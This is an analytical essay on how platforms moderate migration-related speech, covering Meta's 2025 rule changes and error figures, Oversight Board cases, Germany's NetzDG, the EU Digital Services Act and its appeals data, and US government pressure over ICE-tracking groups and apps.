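More recent cases show automated systems making opposite errors about migration. In April 2026 a Facebook user in Ukraine posted a commentary in Russian about a proposal to recruit foreign workers, including Africans. It mocked the public outrage against African migrants and blamed the labour shortage on decades of bad policy, which had left Ukrainians "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". Three users reported the post, for terrorism, hateful conduct and fraud. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026), Meta's automated systems removed it for dehumanising speech, and the company penalised the account. The user appealed, and automated systems upheld the removal.

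The author says the post was meant to support migrants. After the Board took up the case, Meta's specialists called the removal a mistake because the sentence described what some Ukrainians do, not what they are. The rule that allows statements about behaviour, such as "migrants murder", therefore also protects this post, but the automated systems did not apply it. The policy lists "cockroaches" as an example of a banned comparison, so the word may have triggered the removal.

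In the other case, a user posted a fake video in November 2025 in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". Two people, one of them the councillor, reported it for bullying. Meta left it up after the reports and the appeals, without any human review. Meta argued that the video referred only to some refugees. In September 2026, in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a majority held that it accused refugees as a whole of sexual violence and ordered Meta to remove it. A minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions. More than a year after the German ruling, Meta and the Board still disagreed about how to read a general statement about migrants.

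No human reviewer looked at either case before the Board intervened, so relying more on user reports does not guarantee that a person reads the reported post. In the Ukrainian case, the reports led to the wrongful removal.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals?

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting removals of large-scale spam. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%.

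A company can reduce mistakes by judging posts more accurately or by removing fewer of them, as Social Media Today pointed out. The two effects multiply:

$$\frac{\text{mistakes after}}{\text{mistakes before}}=\frac{\text{removals after}}{\text{removals before}}\times\frac{\text{share wrong after}}{\text{share wrong before}}$$

In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals worldwide was wrong. If the share was two in ten in December 2024, better accuracy would have halved the number of mistakes, and removals must also have halved to produce the 75% reduction in mistakes. If the share was already one in ten, accuracy did not improve and removals must have fallen by 75%. This estimate is rough because the reduction is for the United States and the later share is global, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from removing less.

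Other figures fit this explanation. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals fell by as much as 50%, and that Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025. The share of hateful conduct Meta found before anyone reported it also dropped, according to Social Media Today. A drop in removals does not necessarily mean more abuse, because some of the posts Meta used to remove had not broken its rules.

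Meta's pooled accuracy figures are of little use for judging how accurately it moderates hateful conduct, as a rough calculation shows. Meta counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article in a conservative outlet. Meta put the share of wrong removals below 10% on Facebook and below 13% on Instagram, so it must have removed at least 490 million items. If hateful conduct still accounted for about 3.4 million of them, that is 0.7% of the total. Even if Meta had removed every one of those posts wrongly, its overall accuracy would have been less than one percentage point lower than if it had judged them all correctly.

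Meta's main evidence that abuse did not increase is *prevalence*, an estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed roughly level for most kinds of violation in early 2025, though bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. In the first half of 2026, Meta again reported little change outside nudity and violent images.

But prevalence counts only views of posts that the *current* rules forbid. A post saying that all migrants are thieves would have counted in 2024 but does not count now. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 views were of posts that the old rules banned as hateful, and the new rules allow the posts that received 5 of those views. If views of posts that are still banned then rise from 15 to 20, prevalence is unchanged, even though at least 25 of every 100,000 views are now of posts that the old rules banned.

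Meta has also changed how it measures prevalence. In late 2025 it retrained the reviewers who label the samples and attributed several increases to the retraining. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports. It also mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. For hateful conduct, Meta publishes prevalence, removals, appeals, restored posts and the share of violating content it found itself, but it does not break any of these down by the group attacked. A large rise in abuse of migrants might therefore not be visible in the overall figures.

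Meta's enforcement against hate speech shrank but did not stop, as the 3.4 million removals show. Projecting from Meta's announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had warned that the company could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas, including hate speech.

### Did the old rules suppress ordinary debate?

Meta defended the new rules by arguing that people should be able to post what they can say "on TV or the floor of Congress", a phrase that EFF, an American digital-rights group, quotes in its response. The old *written* rules were already fairly permissive by that standard. They allowed calls for deportation, border walls and an end to asylum, so any suppression of these proposals must have come mostly from faulty enforcement. Such errors may have been common if one or two of every ten removals were wrong, but Meta has not published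 the share of wrongful removals for posts about immigration.

The old rules did restrict crime as a subject of mainstream political debate. A user who wrote that illegal immigrants are killing people risked losing the post unless the claim clearly referred to particular people or events. Politicians argue about migrants and crime in most election campaigns, and opponents can answer such claims with statistics. This is a better argument for the change than any based on border policy, but it doesn't justify letting people call migrants filth, which isn't a claim anyone can check.

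The Oversight Board's minority in the Polish and German cases went further than Meta in protecting speech. They would allow removal only when a post makes violence or discrimination likely and imminent, and they wanted voters to have full access to what parties say. They also pointed out that Meta can use measures short of removal. The majority answered that a platform that waits for imminent violence will act too late, and that hateful posts do harm as they accumulate. Migrants and people who aren't white may withdraw from public discussion, which would reduce the total amount of speech.

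The minority called this idea of cumulative harm so elastic that it removes the need to show that a post causes anything. They have a point, because the majority cited experts on anti-migrant violence in Poland and Germany but gave no figure for how many people withdraw. The minority's own standard also has a weakness, because when tensions are low it would leave up a post comparing migrants to cockroaches, which even Meta's current rules forbid.

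EFF supports reducing Meta's automated moderation mistakes but condemns its looser rules, mainly because of what they allow people to say about LGBT people. Meta could have raised its thresholds without lifting its ban on calling migrants thieves or filth. Because it made both changes at once, its figures cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in removals.

The Board asked Meta to study how the new rules affect refugees and asylum seekers and to publish the results. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks before the change, and in June 2025 it was still considering whether such a study was feasible. The human rights report Meta (2025) released that December does not cover the January changes.

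## Does government pressure cause lawful political speech to be removed?

Government pressure has probably caused platforms to remove lawful political speech, but the best evidence concerns direct requests from officials, not laws against hate speech. In April 2026, an American judge found that federal officials had likely coerced Facebook and Apple into removing a group and an app that tracked immigration agents. European laws give platforms a reason to remove lawful posts when in doubt, but nobody has measured how many lawful posts platforms have removed because of these laws.

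### The cheaper mistake

The threshold rule $w/(w+m)$ also works for a platform that counts only its own costs, with $w$ for a lawful post removed and $m$ for an illegal one left up. If each mistake costs ten cents in annoyed users, the platform removes a post when it is more than 50% likely to be illegal. Now suppose a law adds an expected penalty of €1.80 for each illegal post left up, and nothing for a lawful post removed. The threshold falls to

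$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.10+1.80}=0.05$$

Of the posts that barely reach this threshold, 19 in 20 are lawful. Adding an equal penalty for removing lawful posts would return the threshold to 50%, and penalizing only wrongful removals would raise it to 95%.

Legal scholars call the first effect collateral censorship. In *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, Griffin takes the idea from the American law professor Jack Balkin, who argued that companies liable for their users' speech will censor too much to reduce their own risk. Posts about immigration are especially vulnerable to this, because people often disagree about whether a post is hostile and a platform will rarely be certain that it is lawful.

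Real laws rarely put a price on each post, so the actual incentive depends on what triggers a fine.

### Germany's NetzDG

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in October 2017, and anti-migrant hate speech was a key motive for it. Large social networks had to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. The maximum fine for systematic failures was €50 million, as *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) notes. The law set no fine for removing lawful posts.

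The penalties were therefore one-sided, but limiting them to "systematic" failures considerably weakened the incentive to remove too much, because a company that misjudged one difficult post risked almost nothing. Germany fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million in 2022, but for having no reporting channel and no legal agent in Germany, not for leaving particular posts up.

Early figures give little sign of indiscriminate removal. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* reports that Facebook removed 21.2% of the content people complained about under the law, and Twitter removed 10.8%. A company that removed everything doubtful would presumably have removed more. But a low removal rate does not prove that the removals were correct. If only a tenth of the reported posts were illegal, at least half of the posts Facebook removed were lawful.

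Facebook also preferred to remove posts under its own community standards, and those removals did not count as NetzDG removals. Any over-removal the law encouraged could therefore be hidden among the company's ordinary removals. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, concluded that the platforms' NetzDG reports were not a suitable basis for developing the law further.

The law's benefits are also uncertain. Griffin interviewed civil society organisations that work with people targeted by hate speech, and they thought the law had done little to reduce hate speech or make it less visible. They may have missed improvements, because people don't usually notice when posts have been removed, but they had no reason to understate the benefits of a law meant to help them.

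### Deleted comments in three countries

The most cited evidence of over-removal is *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. In June and July 2023, its researchers monitored 60 of the largest political and media pages on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden, for two weeks in each country. They recorded the comments every eight or ten minutes and found that 43,497 of 1,276,731 later disappeared.

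Legal experts from each country then judged random samples of the deleted comments and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal. On average, more than half of all the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion with no insult or attack. One urged people to vote for Éric Zemmour or Marine Le Pen, two French politicians who oppose immigration, and complained that new arrivals get more help than French taxpayers.

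The researchers suggest that NetzDG could explain why Germany's figures are the highest of the three. The last two columns here, calculated from the published rates, show how well the data support that explanation.

| Sample | Comments deleted | Deleted comments that were legal | Legal deletions per 100,000 comments | Illegal deletions per 100,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 580 | 2 |
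| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1,100 | 90 |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 440 | 25 |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11,300 | 130 |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6,300 | 900 |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3,900 | 220 |

On Facebook, legal comments disappeared about half as often in Germany as in France. Germany still had the highest share of legal comments among those deleted, because so few of its deleted comments were illegal. The YouTube figures fit the NetzDG explanation better, since Germany had the most deletions of legal comments, but the channels also differ between countries. The German sample includes Deutsche Welle, which has a large international audience.

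An earlier study used a similar method in Denmark, which had no law like NetzDG and no threat of fines. On five media pages in 2020, 6.2% of comments disappeared, and only 1.1% of those were illegal. The other 98.9% were legal, the same share as on German YouTube.

The study also cannot show who deleted a comment or why, because deletions by users, page owners and the platform look the same from outside. Users delete their own comments, perhaps to fix a typo. Page owners can delete comments too, and half of the 60 pages belonged to politicians or parties, who may want to hide criticism. The platform can remove comments that break its rules. The researchers point out that Meta found roughly 90% of the content it acted on without waiting for reports, but that figure covers only Meta's own actions and does not show what share of these deletions came from Meta.

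The method probably also missed much automated moderation, because a filter could remove a comment within minutes, before the researchers first recorded it. This could distort the comparison between countries. If NetzDG led platforms to remove illegal comments faster in Germany, fewer of those comments would appear in the data, and the legal share of recorded removals would rise even if platforms removed no additional lawful comments.

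A platform may also forbid legal comments, such as spam, insults and hateful remarks that fall short of a crime. Removing them is not over-moderation if the platform's rules ban them, although it does restrict lawful speech.

The think tank concludes that removing too much legal content may be a bigger problem than leaving up illegal content. Its data cannot support that comparison, because the experts judged only deleted comments and nobody counted the illegal ones that stayed up.

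### What the EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which largely replaced NetzDG in 2024, began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The study of deleted comments can't show the Act's effects because the researchers collected their data before then.

The Act keeps part of the old incentive. A platform can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and does not act promptly, and fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. But the Act does not require platforms to search all posts for illegal content, and it has several safeguards for people whose posts are removed:

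- The platform must tell the user why it restricted a post or account. The Commission also publishes these explanations in a database, according to European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*.
- The user can complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely on automation alone.
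- The user can take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts, whose decision does not bind the platform.

The limit on automation applies to the complaint, not to the original removal. A classifier can still remove a post about deportation, and no person has to review the post unless its author complains.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. Supporters of the Act can fairly use this figure to argue that companies' own rules matter far more than legal notices. But the law may still have an effect, because a company worried about fines can write broad terms and remove doubtful posts under them. Facebook's handling of NetzDG complaints illustrates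 how hard it is to separate the influence of company rules from that of the law.

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X for breaching transparency rules. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join X's challenge to the fine. Like Germany's fine on Telegram, this one gives platforms a reason to improve their procedures but little reason to remove more posts.

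### How often platforms reverse themselves

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. Since the Act took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses the companies' official reports to put the share at 39.1% of about 45 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The share is about 35% without Google Shopping, SHEIN and Amazon, three shopping services with especially high reversal rates.

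| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong, so these are not error rates for all moderation. They also combine politics with other subjects, including nudity, scams and product listings. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are better, that its reviews are stricter or that it receives more unfounded complaints. It also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for repeated unfounded complaints, which might deter some people with valid complaints.

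Very few users take a dispute beyond the platform's internal complaint process. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation for Maynard's total. The centre, one of the independent dispute bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. It ruled against platforms in 88% of all decisions, but in only 59% of the 2,907 cases where it saw the content. If Maynard's total also includes many defaults, it reflects platforms' failure to supply content more than bad moderation.

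For hate speech, the centre found errors in both directions:

| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |

The larger number of errors in the second row does not mean that under-moderation is more common, because organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted cases in bulk, including attacks on migrants, and presumably chose cases they expected to win. The first row covers only 77 cases, so even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 56%. The centre also judges posts against the platform's own rules, not the law. Still, platforms chose to leave up a thousand rule-breaking posts after they were reported, which would be hard to reconcile with a policy of removing everything doubtful.

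The automated systems seem to have particular trouble with smaller languages. A Slovak organisation, digiQ, sent in posts, nearly all in Slovak, that attacked Roma people, migrants and others. Filters had missed the posts or the platforms had not assessed them. The centre overturned 84% of the decisions it could review.

Platforms often do not act when they lose a dispute. The centre made more than 1,000 decisions on cases from digiQ and two similar organisations, and knows of only a few that platforms carried out. An external study for the European Commission, summarised in the Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies.

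The Commission has also pressed Meta to make it easier to report content and contest moderation decisions. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram used to take 11 to 20 clicks. Under commitments that became binding on November 30, 2026, Meta has four months to make the reporting tool reachable in two clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta must also simplify complaints about its decisions. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, welcomes easier reporting but notes that the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains unsolved. If reporting becomes much easier and appealing does not, removals of both illegal and lawful content could increase.

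### American pressure to remove less

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most hateful speech, so a law like NetzDG would probably fail in court. Formal pressure on platforms there has mostly been to leave speech up. In 2021, Florida restricted large platforms' power to ban political candidates or limit posts by news organisations, and Texas barred them from removing posts based on viewpoint.

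Under the Texas law, a platform that allowed praise of refugees but removed contempt for them could face a lawsuit for viewpoint discrimination, even if it applied its published rule perfectly. The platform might respond by leaving up both kinds of post or restricting the whole subject.

The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It set aside the lower courts' rulings and sent the cases back because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges posts for a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state may not override those choices to create a better balance of opinions.

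In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice at all if a company tells an AI model only to remove "hateful" content and the model determines what counts as hateful. The Court did not answer the question. A company that writes a detailed policy prompt would seem to have a better claim to have made such a choice than one that leaves the definition to the model.

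Federal agencies have also applied pressure. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, asked the public for accounts of technology companies limiting access to their services because of users' speech or affiliations. Such accounts can reveal kinds of error that companies overlook, but not how common the errors are or which side suffers more, because people chose whether to respond and may not know why a post disappeared. Meta had already loosened its rules in January 2025, so the inquiry cannot have caused that change.

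In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. It later imposed restrictions on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act. The policy authorises immigration investigations, according to Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026), and it affected people who work in fact-checking, research and content moderation. It does not itself require deportation.

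The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents some of these researchers, sued. On July 14, 2026, Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. According to a summary by the legal site internetcases, he found the coalition likely to succeed in its claim of viewpoint discrimination. He accepted that the policy had a "legitimate core" in targeting foreign officials who use state power against speech, but it also reached private researchers and advocates because their work favoured moderation. PolitiFact reports that the two sides dispute whether the five sanctioned people worked for foreign governments. A request to clarify the order is still pending, according to *CITR v. Rubio*, a page by the coalition's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

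There is a fair argument for the policy's core. If a European official threatens to fine an American company and the company then removes an American's post worldwide, American voters cannot hold that official to account. That argument does not extend to punishing researchers who document hate speech, which could leave platforms with less evidence about the abuse they miss. I know of no evidence that the visa policy changed how any platform treated a particular post.

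### Groups and apps that tracked immigration agents

The same federal government has also pressed companies to remove speech. In autumn 2025 Facebook disabled "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", a group for reporting sightings of agents from ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of immigration operations. Other apps, including ICEBlock and Red Dot, also disappeared, according to Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*.

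Officials argued that the tools endangered agents. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said people had used the Facebook group to "dox and target" agents, and she claimed credit on X for the group's removal. Meta said the group had broken its policy against coordinating harm. According to *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al* by FIRE, the free-speech organisation representing the plaintiffs, Apple said Eyes Up contained "mean-spirited" content, although Apple had reviewed and approved the app a month earlier.

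Kassandra Rosado, who created the group, and the company behind Eyes Up sued Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, in February 2026. Judge Jorge Alonso granted them a preliminary injunction on April 17 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rosado v. Bondi*). He found that they would likely prove that the government had suppressed protected speech by coercing Facebook and Apple. The order bars the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from pressuring the two companies over such groups and apps (WBEZ Chicago, *Justice Department can no longer pressure Facebook, Apple to remove ICE-sighting apps*, 2026).

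The evidence that government pressure caused these removals is unusually good. They followed contact from officials, Apple reversed its recent approval, and Bondi publicly took credit. By contrast, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs could not sufficiently link the removal of their own posts to those contacts. The Court decided only that these plaintiffs could not bring the case, not that the contacts were harmless.

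But the Chicago ruling is preliminary. Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos* notes that Apple and Facebook are not parties, so they did not have to defend their stated reasons in court. Either company might have acted under its own rules anyway, though this is less plausible for Eyes Up because Apple had earlier approved the app.

Posts that give an agent's location raise a safety concern because they could help someone attack the agent, but they could also help a resident film an arrest or avoid one. FIRE compares such posts to warnings about speed traps, which American courts have protected. A platform could remove threats and home addresses but allow sightings of agents on duty, just as a hate speech rule can ban threats against migrants but allow calls for deportation.

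Axios' *How TikTok became a flashpoint in the ICE firestorm* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Meta began blocking links to ICE List, a website that names people it claims work for the Department of Homeland Security. This is a harder case because naming officials can serve accountability but can also expose them and their families, and a mistake on the list could harm someone who doesn't work for the department.

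Nobody has shown that a classifier decided any of these removals. Software presumably enforces a block on links, but the question in the Chicago case was whether officials had pressured a company. Better training data or a different threshold would not have prevented such pressure.

### TikTok's missing views

A new, majority-American joint venture took over TikTok's American business on January 22, 2026. Within days, users complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of ICE, and many blamed the new owners. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review and called on the state's Department of Justice to determine whether TikTok had broken the law, according to JURIST's *California governor announces investigation into TikTok over reports of content suppression* (2026). He was responding to a post about a different complaint, that users could not mention the sex offender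 Jeffrey Epstein.

TikTok blamed a power outage at a data centre for slow loading, failed uploads and videos that showed zero views even when people had watched them, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). Someone who posted a video about ICE that weekend and saw zero views would have had good reason to suspect censorship but no way to check.

Eight academics later examined view counts for more than 100,000 videos, including some about ICE and about Renee Good, whom an ICE agent had killed that month. The outage appears to have disrupted all kinds of posts, not political ones in particular, according to Michigan Public (2026). This is fairly strong evidence against broad suppression of videos about ICE, but it can't exclude selective treatment of a few videos. The view counts are also hard to interpret because the fault affected the counts themselves.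 No one has shown that a moderation model singled out criticism of ICE, or that the government asked TikTok to do so.

### What should governments require?

People who want fewer removals argue that governments should stop penalising platforms for lawful or doubtful speech, and that platforms should remove little beyond what is illegal. Their best argument is that wrongful removals are harder to see than failures to remove. A minister can point to a hateful post that stayed online, but nobody can point to the argument about asylum that a filter deleted in its first minute, and most people whose posts are removed never appeal. *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (Alkiviadou, 2025), which critically assesses both NetzDG and the Digital Services Act, comes from the same think tank as the study of deleted comments.

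The main difficulty for this position, which the Oversight Board's majority raised, is that abuse also drives people out of debates. Griffin cites several studies in which people targeted by hate speech withdrew from discussions or censored themselves. Nobody has measured how much speech is lost this way compared with how much removals suppress, which weakens confident claims on either side.

Others want stronger protection for people attacked in posts. They can point to the Appeals Centre's hate speech cases, in which platforms had often failed to enforce their own rules. Enforcing those rules in Slovak as well as in English would not require new restrictions on opinions. But a platform under pressure to catch more abuse may lower its threshold for removing posts, and readers cannot tell from a campaign group's list of missed posts how many permitted posts are removed as a result.

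Griffin, who shares the aim of reducing hate speech, proposes that regulators look beyond deletion to platform design, for example whether platforms recommend hateful groups. This would leave more posts online. But it is harder for users to tell when a platform is not recommending their posts than when it deletes them, and the TikTok complaints show how quickly people suspect political motives when they cannot see why they lost their audience.

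A third approach leaves the rules to platforms but regulates their procedure, requiring them to explain their decisions and allow appeals and outside review. Its great advantage is that the government does not have to decide whether "deportation rhetoric" is hateful. It also has some experimental support. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which the possibility of an outside appeal made providers' moderation decisions more accurate. In that game, the outside decision was binding, and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won.

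Decisions in the EU system don't bind platforms, and all eleven certified bodies are currently free to users. Sullivan and colleagues worry that free appeals reward quantity over quality. They write from the perspective of a partnership of platforms, which pay for the disputes. A fee would discourage weak complaints, but it would also discourage people with little money, including many recent migrants.

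Appeal decisions can also come too late. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision, longer than many election campaigns, so a voter whose post about border policy was removed a month before polling day could win the appeal only after the election. Even a quick, fair appeal only checks whether the platform followed its rule. If the rule bans a lawful opinion about immigration, the user will lose.
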